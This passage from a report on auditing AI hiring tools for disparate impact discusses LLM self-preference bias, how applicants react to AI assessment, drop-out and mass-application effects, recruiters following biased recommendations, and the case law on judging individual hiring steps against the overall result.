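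Most models strongly preferred their own summaries to human-written ones. After controlling for writing quality, the researchers put this bias at 67% to 82% for the major models. The bias is the difference between two selection rates, so 82% means that a model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The results were much less consistent when a model compared its summary with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own, but GPT-4o had no consistent preference.

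Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

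Those comparisons probably exaggerate the effect in practice, because the models saw only two summaries of the same person's career and could judge only style. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test in which the screening model could also see the applicant's CV. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10, producing 414,000 scores in total.

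When the screening models were given only the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the highest-scoring ones, at 0.45 points above average. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that people can run on a laptop, wrote the lowest-scoring ones, at 0.53 points below. With the CV included, the best writer's advantage shrank to 0.12 points. The models' assessments of which candidates were strong agreed closely, and the differences between writers were mostly in style. In particular, the screening models gave higher scores to letters whose content stayed close to the job description.

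Small differences in score can still decide who gets an interview. As a worst case, the researchers gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters written by Llama-3.1-8B and the 25 weaker ones letters written by DeepSeek V3.2. On average, 1.8 more of the stronger candidates fell out of the top 25 than when everyone used Llama-3.1-8B. Random variation and other effects of adding a letter already displaced about two, so using different models for the two groups roughly doubled the number. This test was deliberately extreme, since real candidates of similar strength use a mixture of tools.

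Pagan and colleagues argue that poorer applicants are at a disadvantage because they can only use free models that run on their own computers. They did not measure who uses which model, and the argument seems overstated, because anyone with an internet connection can use a free version of a commercial chatbot. They are right that an employer cannot see this bias in its ordinary records, which don't show how applicants wrote their applications.

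The effect on an impact ratio would depend on how much the groups differ in their use of AI. Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B use the model that the employer's tool prefers, and the two groups are otherwise identical. If using it raises the chance of making the shortlist by 23%, the ratio is 0.94, and if it raises the chance by 60%, the ratio is 0.87. Both ratios are above four-fifths despite the large difference in use, but the tool's preference could bring the ratio below that threshold in combination with another gap, such as unequal access to referrals.

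An employer can test its own tool by submitting the same facts in several styles, including plain human writing, and comparing the scores. The choice of screening model also matters, because in the test with CVs, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least sensitive to who had written the letter and DeepSeek V3.2 was the most sensitive.

### Acting the part for an AI

People also change how they describe themselves when they think software will judge them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In most of them, some participants were told that an AI would assess them and others that a person would. The AI group consistently presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

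In one of the more realistic studies, 1,789 people ranked eight qualities by how well they described them, and their rankings decided who could join a real research pool. People who expected an algorithm to judge them ranked analytical qualities higher. A small field test with 278 freelancers on the platform Upwork had a similar result. On a scale from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical), freelancers rated themselves 4.41 for a job with AI screening and 4.02 for the same job with a human recruiter, though the researchers could not fully randomize who saw which job.

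The cause seems to be a belief that AI values analysis over feeling. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to think of reasons this belief might be wrong, the effect disappeared. Telling people that a human would make the final decision only reduced the effect.

The shift could change who gets a job. In one study, the researchers imagined an employer that accepts only people who rate themselves above 6 out of 7 for analytical thinking. About 27% of participants would have passed under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Few employers would hire on a single self-rating, but personality questionnaires do rely on such answers, so a questionnaire that an employer validated with human assessors may work differently once applicants know that AI will score it.

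If everyone shifts by the same amount, the impact ratio changes little. In the study that looked for differences between people, only age had a significant effect. Younger people adjusted more, and the shift was not detectable above about age 62. A tool that rewards analytical answers could therefore disadvantage older applicants. The evidence is weak because the researchers tested many characteristics, and one significant result could easily be due to chance.

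Disclosure rules like those in New York City, Illinois and the EU may make the effect more common. Applicants have a strong claim to know about AI screening, so telling them accurately what the tool screens for is a better response than secrecy. Otherwise they will act on their own guesses about what an AI scores highly, and people with contacts at the company may guess better than the rest.

### Who gets help, and when it narrows a gap

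We know little about who uses these kinds of help. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey in which most job seekers said they used AI for their applications, but they give no breakdown by race, gender or income. Armstrong and Metaxa's small student survey found no significant differences on any of the three. Whitening is the clear exception, since only people who expect to lose from showing their race have a reason to do it. An auditor should therefore ask a sample of applicants what help they used, rather than assume that one group has more. The questions should be separate from the application, with a promise that the answers will not affect the result.

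Help can narrow a gap as well as widen it. Suppose two groups are equally able, but a résumé scorer marks group B down by 4 points because many of its members write in a second language. Group A averages 60 and group B averages 56, and 15.9% of A and 8.1% of B pass a cutoff of 70, a ratio of 0.51. A free grammar checker adds 1 point for group A, whose members make few errors, and 4 points for group B. The pass rates rise to 18.4% and 15.9%, and the ratio to 0.86. The checker narrows the gap because it removes an error in the score and everyone can get it. If it cost money and only group A bought it, the ratio would fall to 0.44.

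Employers can influence which of these happens. An employer that offers every applicant the same practice test and builds a spelling checker into the application form removes much of the advantage of applicants who can pay for them. It can also ask for verifiable dates, licenses and work samples, and give less weight to polished prose. If the job does not involve writing, the employer loses little by ignoring the prose.

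## Who applies and who stays away

Some applicants drop out when they learn that the next step is a 40-minute interview with software, or that an AI will judge their answers. A screening tool that deters people in this way changes the denominator of its own selection rates.

In the example at the start of the report, the women who stayed away would have failed. The effect is more serious when some of the people who leave would have passed. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women want a job, and the tool would pass 30% of each group. The employer then adds a long assessment, which drives away 400 women and no men:

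| | No one leaves | 400 women leave, 120 of whom would have passed | 400 women leave, 80 of whom would have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women assessed | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Women who pass | 300 | 180 | 220 |
| Women's selection rate | 30% | 30% | 37% |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

If the women who leave are typical, the employer loses 120 good candidates and the audit result stays the same. If they are somewhat weaker on average, it loses 80 good candidates and the women's selection rate goes up. Men's impact ratio would then be 0.82, which would suggest that the tool favors women. In general, if *k* of a group's *n* members would pass, and *d* members leave, *q* of whom would have passed, the group's selection rate rises whenever *q*/*d* is less than *k*/*n*.

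An audit should therefore report each group's pass rate and the number of people who pass. *Applicant attraction effects on adverse impact, diversity, and job performance*, a master's thesis from the University of Illinois, similarly tracks both adverse impact and the minority share of hires in its hiring simulations.

### Two experiments on AI and the gender gap

Two field experiments by overlapping teams of economists tested how real applicants react to automated assessment. In the first, reported in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci recruited a web developer in the United States in 2021 and 2022. They invited all 726 people who had expressed interest, about three-quarters of them men, to type answers to five interview questions. The invitation told a randomly chosen group that AI software would evaluate their answers, and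 told the rest that a hiring team would.

| | Told a hiring team would evaluate | Told AI would evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Women who completed the interview | 52% | 69% |
| Men who completed the interview | 60% | 48% |
| Women's share of completed applications | 22% | 29% |

The changes for women (*p* = 0.03) and men (*p* = 0.01) are both statistically significant, but the change in the makeup of the pool is not (*p* = 0.11). Judging from the published rates, only about 50 women were in the AI group, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In a separate survey of 129 American tech workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI. That could explain why more women finished, but not why fewer men did, since men expected about the same bias from both.

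The second experiment began in April 2024 and covered 3,296 American applicants for jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, assigned them at random to one of three next steps:

- Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did.
- A small group of 94 people got an invitation to a live interview on Zoom, and 68% took part.
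- The rest had to record answers to five questions, of up to two minutes each, with no interviewer present. Only 40% did.

Within the recorded group, the researchers also varied whether AI or people would evaluate the answers. Completion was 3 percentage points lower when AI was mentioned, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17) and was about the same for women and men. Recording answers alone put people off much more than the AI did.

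Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview, although they were equally likely to click the link. There was no similar gap by race. Strong candidates left about as often as everyone else. Among the top 10% by résumé score, 92% clicked the link but only 44% completed a recorded interview. In a follow-up survey of 606 people with relevant skills, those who imagined a recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% among those who imagined a live one. They also considered the recorded interview less fair.

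### Whether the results conflict

The experiments' results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the first gave everyone the same typed interview and so could not measure whether the interview itself put people off. But the results do differ on how mentioning AI affects women relative to men. It raised women's completion rate relative to men's by about 30 points in the first experiment and about 2 in the second, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance (*z* = 2.8).

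Both experiments took place in the United States, so country cannot explain the difference in results. The type of job might, since the first experiment was in a field dominated by men, while 71% of the applicants for the content creator job in the second were women. The wording of the emails also differed. The first email said the AI would read answers for "personality, work-based traits and inter-personal skills," while the second followed the interview platform's standard invitation.

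Timing is another plausible explanation. The first experiment predates ChatGPT, when few applicants had much experience with AI. In a more recent survey by the hiring software company Greenhouse, 63% of 2,950 job seekers had been interviewed by an AI, and they reported nearly identical bias from AI and humans, according to HR Dive. If women no longer expect AI to be fairer, they have less reason to prefer it, though nobody has tested this directly. The second experiment deserves more weight for current hiring because it is newer and more than 1,000 women took part in its recorded interviews.

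### How AI and recruiters scored the people who finished

In the second experiment, both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters scored the 1,019 completed interviews. The AI read only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. Their shortlists were quite different:

| | Share of those who finished | Share of the recruiters' top quarter | Share of the AI's top quarter |
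|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% |
| Underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants | 32% | 30% | 37% |

These figures imply an impact ratio of about 0.84 for women when recruiters choose and about 0.65 for men when the AI chooses. An audit of the AI would therefore flag adverse impact against men.

The AI's scores may have been more accurate than the recruiters'. An applicant who scored one standard deviation higher with the AI was 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role a year later, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. But getting a job doesn't show that someone does it well, and other employers may have used similar software to choose whom to hire.

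Drop-out changes the ratios again, because women completed the recorded interview at about 0.88 times the men's rate. Counting from the invitation, the women's ratio with recruiters falls from 0.84 to about 0.74, below the four-fifths threshold. With the AI, women are still selected at a higher rate than men.

The earlier experiment also found that AI scores could help women. Evaluators who saw applicants' names rated women 2.9 points lower than men on a 100-point scale. The gap was no longer significant when Avery and colleagues also showed evaluators the AI's scores.

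### Long assessments

An AI interview can also be a conversation, with follow-up questions. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested one that takes 30 to 40 minutes on the recruitment platform micro1. They randomly chose 25,536 of 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job to invite, and only 25% of those invited completed the interview. Some of the others would presumably have dropped out at any next step, as did 15% of those who only had to click a link in the recorded-interview experiment.

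Women were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out, so their completion rate was roughly 0.94 times the men's. Age, gender, education, experience and résumé score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who left. The study did not report drop-out by race.

Aka and colleagues suggest that applicants who finished the interview were more motivated. Five months later, they checked LinkedIn for some of the applicants, mostly those with the best résumé scores. About 22% of those who had completed the interview listed a new job, compared with 16% of those who had not. Even among those who completed the interview but failed it, 21% listed one. This fits their explanation, but someone who works two jobs or looks after children may want the job just as much and have less time for a 40-minute interview.

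Recruiters could shortlist applicants who had not done the interview, but in practice they ignored these applicants. An audit of the interview scores would cover about 6,400 people and leave out 19,133 whom the employer had effectively rejected.

### Telling applicants that an employer uses AI

Notices about the use of algorithms, which some laws require, may also put people off. For *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, Bana and Boudreau (2023) emailed 4,534 students at an American university to recommend short-term jobs. Some emails attributed the recommendation to an algorithm, some attributed it to the employer and some gave no source. Mentioning the algorithm lowered the share who clicked by 2.3 percentage points, or 28% of the average rate. Mentioning the employer made no difference. A later version of the study, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, also found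 a drop of about a quarter. *No Thanks, Dear AI!*, an experiment with 2,000 people in public-sector recruitment, also found that disclosure reduced interest.

The effect was much smaller when people made a more considered choice. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026), 1,191 people in Britain wrote short applications and decided whether to submit them. Submitting paid £16 if their application ranked first of four and nothing otherwise, while staying out paid a guaranteed £4.

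| Who evaluates | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A person who sees the AI's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| AI that sees the person's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| AI alone | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Both men and women were significantly less likely to apply when AI alone, rather than a person, would evaluate them, but the difference between the sexes was small. This difference came mainly from people who had avoided a competition earlier in the experiment. The women in that group received the highest scores of any subgroup from AI alone, yet were among the least likely to apply. An impact ratio does not reveal the absence of qualified applicants like them.

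These experiments put the disclosure where people would see it. New York City accepts a notice on an employer's careers page, which many applicants may never read, so a legal notice could have a smaller effect. None of the studies measured how an actual legal notice affects applicants of different races.

Employers must give a required notice even if it discourages people, but they can choose its wording. Claiming that the AI is unbiased is unlikely to help. In a survey of nearly 250 people, described in the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*, applicants did not believe such claims. Explaining what the tool assesses and whether a person makes the decision may be more useful. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,919 job seekers, people who thought employers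 had a right to use AI this way were less likely to say they would withdraw. This is a correlation, so it does not show that a better explanation would keep people from withdrawing.

### Mass applying

Applicants can also change an impact ratio by sending more applications. AI makes applications quick to produce, and the pymetrics simulation showed why people might want to send dozens. For the micro1 job, recruiters shortlisted 35 of the 8,957 applicants who did not have to do the AI interview, a selection rate of 0.4%.

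If an employer interviews 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women, the impact ratio is 1.00. Now suppose another 1,000 men apply, using software that sends their résumés to every vacancy, and none of them is suitable. The men's interview rate falls to 5% and their impact ratio to 0.50, although the employer treats everyone as before. The extra applications can also hide a real gap. If the employer had interviewed only 50 of the women, the extra men would raise the women's ratio from 0.50 to 1.00.

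An auditor can check for this by recalculating the ratio for only the applicants who meet the job's basic requirements. The report should also keep the ratio for all applicants, because a requirement can itself exclude one group.

More applications do not make the ratio much more precise if the number of people shortlisted stays the same. If an employer shortlists 18 men and 17 women from equally large pools, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 1.83. That interval is almost the same whether each pool has 5,000 applicants or 50,000.

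People who apply repeatedly can also skew an audit that combines vacancies. Someone who applies unsuccessfully for 50 vacancies at one company adds 50 rejections to their group's total. *On the Consequences of Frequent Applicants in Adverse Impact Analyses* (Dunleavy, Mueller and colleagues, 2008) examines this problem with a simulation. An audit that combines vacancies should give results by person as well as by application.

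### Counting the people who leave

An employer that asks for race and gender at the start of the application can follow each group through the later steps. It should record how many people it invited and how many started, finished or withdrew. HireVue (2025) notes that "completion rate" has no agreed definition. Some employers divide by everyone they invited, others by those who viewed the instructions or started the assessment. If a notice puts women off before they start, a rate based only on those who started will not show it.

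These records miss anyone who read the job posting and never applied. To estimate whether a group is missing, an auditor needs an outside benchmark:

| Compare applicants with | Useful for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants before the employer introduced the tool | Spotting a sudden change | The job market, pay or advertising may have changed too |
| Applicants for similar jobs without the tool | Separating the tool's effect from a general trend | The jobs may attract different people |
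| Qualified workers within commuting distance | Checking whether recruitment reaches everyone who could do the job | "Qualified" is hard to define, and many of them are not looking for work |
| The general population | Rules that people know will exclude them | Most people are neither qualified nor interested |

The choice of benchmark can decide the result. Women made up 24% of the people who expressed interest in the web developer job. Avery and colleagues cite figures that put women at 25% of American tech workers but 50% of the wider science and engineering workforce. Women applied at 0.95 times the men's rate when compared with tech workers, but at only 0.32 times when compared with the wider workforce. The tech-worker benchmark is closer to the job, but it leaves out women whom earlier discrimination kept out of tech.

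Courts have accepted different benchmarks depending on the problem. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court used national figures to assess Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards, because women who knew they were too small might not have applied. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided the same day, it compared a district's teachers with qualified teachers in the area, because most people lack the qualifications to teach.

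No benchmark shows why people stayed away, but an employer that suspects its assessment is the reason can give a random half of applicants a shorter version and compare how many people from each demographic group reach an interview. Only a large employer could learn much about group differences this way. The recorded-interview experiment had about 3,100 people, and its finding that the new step reduced women's completion by 7 points more than men's still narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

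## Auditing the whole hiring process

A whole-process audit has to study people as well as software, because applicants choose how to apply and rewrite their applications, and recruiters decide what to do with the scores. Researchers who study online platforms have a method for this, the sociotechnical audit, which *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) defines as two audits of one system. In the algorithm audit, the auditor changes the software's inputs and observes its outputs. In the user audit, the auditor changes what the software shows people and observes how they respond.

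They tested the method on targeted advertising with 244 paid volunteers, who installed a browser extension that recorded every ad they saw for a week. In the second week, the extension paired the volunteers at random and swapped their ads, so each person saw the ads meant for a stranger. People responded better to their own ads on every measure, including clicks, interest and recognition. But responses to the stranger's ads improved after a week of exposure, so part of the advantage of targeting may come from repetition, which an audit of the ad software alone could not have found.

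In hiring, both applicants and recruiters respond to the software. A matched-application test is an algorithm audit, and the experiments in which researchers told some applicants that an AI would evaluate them were, in effect, user audits. Recruiters are harder to experiment on. Lam and colleagues note that journalists who audited sentencing software could not have asked judges to rule using different algorithms. For the same reason, an employer should not give recruiters false recommendations about real applicants, though it can hide the true recommendations for some applicants.

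### Six steps

For an employer that uses a hiring tool, the procedure is:

1. Map every route from first contact to offer.
2. Log each person's route, stages, dates and outcomes.
3. Calculate impact ratios by stage, by route and overall.
4. Repeat the calculation on fresh applications.
5. Run the tool on the same applications with and without common kinds of help.
6. Survey applicants, including those who withdrew.

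The map should begin with who sees the vacancy. In an experiment that Lam and colleagues cite, Google showed ads for high-paying jobs more often to accounts registered as male. Applicants also arrive by routes other than the advertised vacancy, and referrals are only one of these. In the survey by Armstrong and Metaxa, 45% of students had used their university's career service, 34% had connected with a company's own recruiter and 12% with an outside recruiter. An employer's official chart of its process may show none of these routes, so the auditor should also find out how each of the last 50 people hired reached the employer.

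The log needs a row for each event, because one row per person would hide what happened on the way. A few invented entries:

| Applicant | Date | Route | Stage | Tool's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | March 3 | Careers page | Résumé screen | Version 2.1, score 64, cutoff 70 | Rejected by tool |
| 1042 | March 3 | Careers page | Résumé screen | Version 2.1, score 78, cutoff 70 | Passed |
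| 1042 | March 9 | Careers page | Recruiter review | Recruiter saw the score | Rejected by recruiter |
| 1043 | March 4 | Referral | Recruiter review | Never scored | Interview |
| 1044 | March 5 | Careers page | Recorded interview | None | Withdrew after invitation |

Some applicants change routes. The PhD student who heard nothing for two months, then named an employee in her application and got an interview, should be logged twice, with both dates. Counting her only as a referral would omit the careers page's failure from the log.

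Auditors need step 4 because applicants adapt. The auditor should keep a copy of last year's tool and run it on this year's applications. Any change in the ratio then comes from the applicants. Running this year's tool on the same applications shows the effect of changes made by the employer or vendor. In the earlier example of unequal coaching, the ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.69 because of the applicants and then to 0.63 because the employer raised its cutoff.

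The auditor can combine the results of steps 5 and 6 to estimate the gap in pass rates caused by unequal use of language models. Suppose a model rewrites a set of real résumés without altering any facts, and the tool's pass rate rises from 30% to 38%. If 60% of surveyed applicants in group A and 40% in group B use such a model, the expected gap from rewriting is 0.20 × 8, or 1.6 percentage points. This assumes that rewriting helps both groups equally, which the auditor can check by testing each group's résumés separately.

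A survey can show what help applicants used and why they withdrew, but not whether a tool scored them. Of the students Armstrong and Metaxa studied, 77% did not know how employers had used their data and 83% had received no feedback. Applicants who withdrew will be the least willing to answer, so the employer should pay for responses and report the response rate by group.

### Splitting the gap

An overall gap between two groups can arise because they take different routes or because they fare differently on the same route. In the referral example, 30% of group A and 10% of group B had a referral, and group A applicants did as well as group B applicants on each route, so the whole ten-point gap came from unequal access to referrals.

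If the groups also fare differently on a route, the gap has three parts:

*s(A)* − *s(B)* = [*r(A)* − *r(B)*] · (*q̄* − *t̄*) + *r̄* · [*q(A)* − *q(B)*] + (1 − *r̄*) · [*t(A)* − *t(B)*].

As before, *r* is the share of a group with a referral, *q* is the interview rate of referred applicants, and *t* is the tool's pass rate. A bar over a symbol means the average of the two groups' figures. The first part reflects access to referrals, the second reflects how well referred applicants do, and the third reflects the tool. Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition.

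In the table the referral shares stay at 30% and 10%, and the last four columns are in percentage points.

| Tool passes, A and B | Referred applicants interviewed, A and B | Overall, A and B | Gap | From access | From referred applicants' success | From the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 80% and 80% | 45% and 35% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% and 25% | 80% and 80% | 45% and 30.5% | 14.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 4 |
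| 30% and 20% | 80% and 80% | 45% and 26% | 19 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| 30% and 40% | 80% and 80% | 45% and 44% | 1 | 9 | 0 | −8 |
| 30% and 30% | 80% and 55% | 45% and 32.5% | 12.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |

In the third row, the tool's average pass rate is 25%, so a referral raises an applicant's chance of passing by 55 points on average. Group A's referral rate is 20 points higher, which adds 0.20 × 55 = 11 points to the gap between the groups. On average, 80% of applicants go through the tool, which passes group A at a rate 10 points higher, and this adds 0.80 × 10 = 8 points.

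In the fourth row, a referral route that favors group A offsets a tool whose impact ratio for group A is 0.75, so the overall impact ratio looks excellent at 0.98.

The split shows the auditor where to look, but it doesn't predict how much a particular fix would narrow the gap. If the employer in the third row fixed only the tool, so that it passed 30% of both groups, the gap would fall by 9 points, not the 8 that the split attributes to the tool. If it fixed only access, by raising group B's referrals to 30%, the gap would fall by 12 points, not the 11 attributed to access. The effect of each fix depends on whether the other has been made, so the auditor should recalculate the total for any change the employer is considering. The split also doesn't explain why group B has fewer referrals.

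### What recruiters do with the recommendation

Many employers say that a person makes the final decision. Whether this narrows a gap between groups depends on how often recruiters override the tool's recommendations, and for which applicants.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on biased recommendations. (Kyra Wilson, who led it, also tested embedding models with Caliskan; she is not the Wilson who audited pymetrics.) The team recruited 575 people in the United States online to act as recruiters, and 528 gave usable data. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two résumés came from White men, two from equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and one from someone unqualified. Participants made their first set of picks alone and later sets with recommendations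 from a simulated AI.

Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. That makes it possible to work out selection rates from the published results. These are for high-status jobs such as construction manager:

| The AI recommended | Participants who picked both White candidates | Implied selection rate, White | Implied selection rate, other group | Lower rate divided by higher |
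|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 49% | 75% | 75% | 0.99 |
| One from each group | 49% | 74% | 76% | 0.98 |
| White candidates more often | 75% | 88% | 63% | 0.71 |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 95% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Only the other group | 9% | 55% | 95% | 0.57 |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices closely matched the AI's, with no statistically significant difference. Even among participants who called the AI's recommendations poor, a recommendation of only non-White candidates for a high-status job cut the chance of picking both White candidates by about 45 percentage points. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to help somewhat, but none of the specific comparisons was statistically significant.

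This is good evidence that a biased recommendation can sway a choice between similar candidates, but it probably overstates how often recruiters follow such recommendations in practice. The four qualified candidates were deliberately equal, so participants could follow the AI without picking a weaker one. Participants were also not professional recruiters and would never have to work with the people they picked. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias.

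Evidence from real hiring is mixed too. Recruiters on the micro1 platform could shortlist applicants who had skipped the AI interview, but in practice ignored them. But when professional recruiters scored recorded interviews themselves, their shortlist had far fewer women than the AI's. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings article by the researchers who ran the résumé experiment, argues that requiring a human in the loop does not deal with the problem. The article is right that such a rule guarantees little, because it does not require anyone to check what the human does.

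An employer can check from its log. Suppose the tool recommends 400 of 1,000 applicants in each group, a ratio of 1.00:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended and interviewed | 300 of 400 (75%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Not recommended but interviewed anyway | 30 of 600 (5%) | 12 of 600 (2%) |
| All interviews | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 252 of 1,000 (25%) |

The impact ratio for interviews is 0.76. The gap comes entirely from recruiters, who turned down more of group B's recommended applicants and interviewed fewer of those the tool rejected. The employer can measure how much the recommendation influences recruiters by hiding it for a random share of applications and comparing the gaps. If the gap is smaller without the recommendation, showing it makes the disparity worse, whereas a larger gap means the recommendation was restraining recruiters' own preferences.

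### The step and the total in court

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state of Connecticut argued that a fair overall result excused an unfair step in its promotion process. Four Black employees of its welfare department had worked as provisional supervisors for nearly two years when they failed a written test they had to pass to keep the job. Lawyers said at oral argument that 26 of 48 Black candidates and 206 of 259 white candidates had passed.

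About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of those who had passed. It considered their past work, supervisors' recommendations and seniority, and applied what the appeals court called an affirmative action program.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42%) | 35 of 206 (17%) | 2.49 |
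| Promoted, of everyone tested | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 1.70 |

The ratios of successive steps multiply to give the total (0.68 × 2.49 = 1.70). The gap on the test alone is highly significant (*z* = 3.8). Connecticut argued that the result in the last row was a complete defense.

The Court, in an opinion by Justice Brennan, rejected this five to four, because Title VII protects individual employees. Justice Powell led the dissent. The state could still defeat the four employees' claim by showing that the test measured skills a supervisor needs.

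Federal agencies had been more lenient in the Uniform Guidelines four years earlier, saying they would not usually expect an employer to examine each component if the total process had no adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). That was only a promise about how the agencies would use their discretion. It gives employers very little protection now that the agencies have stopped bringing disparate impact cases, because private plaintiffs can still rely on *Teal*.

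Plaintiffs must usually name a specific practice. The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion gives the practical reason that an employer cannot justify a practice nobody has identified. The opinion also criticizes the Guidelines for making employers find the component that causes a gap, which it says is the plaintiff's job. A plaintiff can name recruiters' judgment as the practice, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that disparate impact covers subjective decisions as well as tests.

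Logging each stage separately therefore helps both employers and plaintiffs. Plaintiffs can challenge a whole process only if its elements cannot be separated, so an employer with good records can limit their challenge to one step. Plaintiffs can use the same records to find the step most worth challenging.

The overall result still matters because it is what applicants experience, and it can reveal a gap that builds up over several steps even when the gap at each step looks minor. Even on the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading, statistics can support a claim that an employer has a pattern of intentional discrimination. But an employer should not correct the overall result by favoring one race at a later stage, as Connecticut apparently did, because white candidates would have strong grounds for a disparate treatment claim today.

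### Objections to a wider audit

Cost is an obvious concern when auditing the whole hiring process. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) warns that auditing an ad platform from outside takes substantial money, effort and time. It recommends cooperative audits, in which the platform gives auditors special access under rules that protect their independence. An employer's own auditor already has that access, and most of the log already exists in the applicant tracking system. The experiments and surveys are the expensive part. Their cost could justify stopping after step 3 for a firm with 200 applicants a year, but not for one with 200,000.

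Lam and colleagues regard independent outsiders as the gold standard for audits, but an outsider cannot see referrals or recruiters' decisions. The best available compromise is probably a contract like the one behind the 2021 pymetrics audit, which provided for payment in full before the results and a right to publish.

Privacy is a more serious concern, because a file that joins people's race, contacts and reasons for withdrawing could seriously harm them if it were leaked or misused. The Guidelines already call for safeguards to ensure that employers use demographic records only for appropriate purposes, such as measuring adverse impact. Employers should keep race and gender in a separate file that recruiters cannot open, linked to the log by an ID number. The log can record that an applicant had a referral without naming the friend who gave it. In the advertising study, volunteers could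 see everything the extension had collected and delete any of it. Employers could let people do the same with their survey answers, but not with the log, because deletions would distort the selection rates.

Every split also leaves fewer applicants in each group. If an employer has 200 applicants from group B and 10% have referrals, the audit of that route includes only 20 people. If 16 of them get interviews, the rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. The auditor should therefore calculate the overall result first, combine evidence across similar jobs with the Mantel-Haenszel test, and treat results from small groups as reasons to investigate further. Under the Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), employers with too few selections to judge the overall result should keep collecting data on the components.

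Vendors cannot audit the whole hiring process alone because they hold only some of the records. The vendor has the score and the model version, the employer has the applicant's route and any offer, and a job board has the record of who saw the advertisement. The employer is best placed to join these records because only it deals with all the others. It can more easily negotiate a shared applicant number and a right to export the scores before signing the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

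The hardest objection is that an audit of the whole process may hold nobody responsible. If the report finds only that "the process" has a ratio of 0.58, the vendor can blame referrals, the recruiters can blame the vendor, and the employer can blame society. Splitting the gap into parts partly answers this objection, provided that someone is responsible for each part. The head of recruiting could answer for who may skip the screen, hiring managers could answer for interviews, and the vendor and whoever set the cutoff could answer for the tool. Two parties will share responsibility for some of the gap, as the sums above showed. An employer also cannot control who its applicants' friends are, although it did decide to let a friend's recommendation get someone past the tool.

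### Audits that come close

There is no well-known example of an employer or regulator completing an audit of a whole hiring process that includes an automated tool. Armstrong and Metaxa call for such audits but don't cite a completed one. An employer that had done one privately would have little reason to publish it, because plaintiffs could use the results against it.

Several studies have some of the data needed to audit a whole hiring process. Petersen's analysis of the technology company comes closest in design, because it included every applicant and how each had reached the company, but its records end in 1994. The pymetrics study had millions of recommendations but none of the employers' decisions. The experiment with recorded interviews followed people from invitation to shortlist, but they had all reached the employer by the same route. For now, some of the fullest records of a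 selection process come from lawsuits like *Teal*, where the court had the number of candidates at every step.
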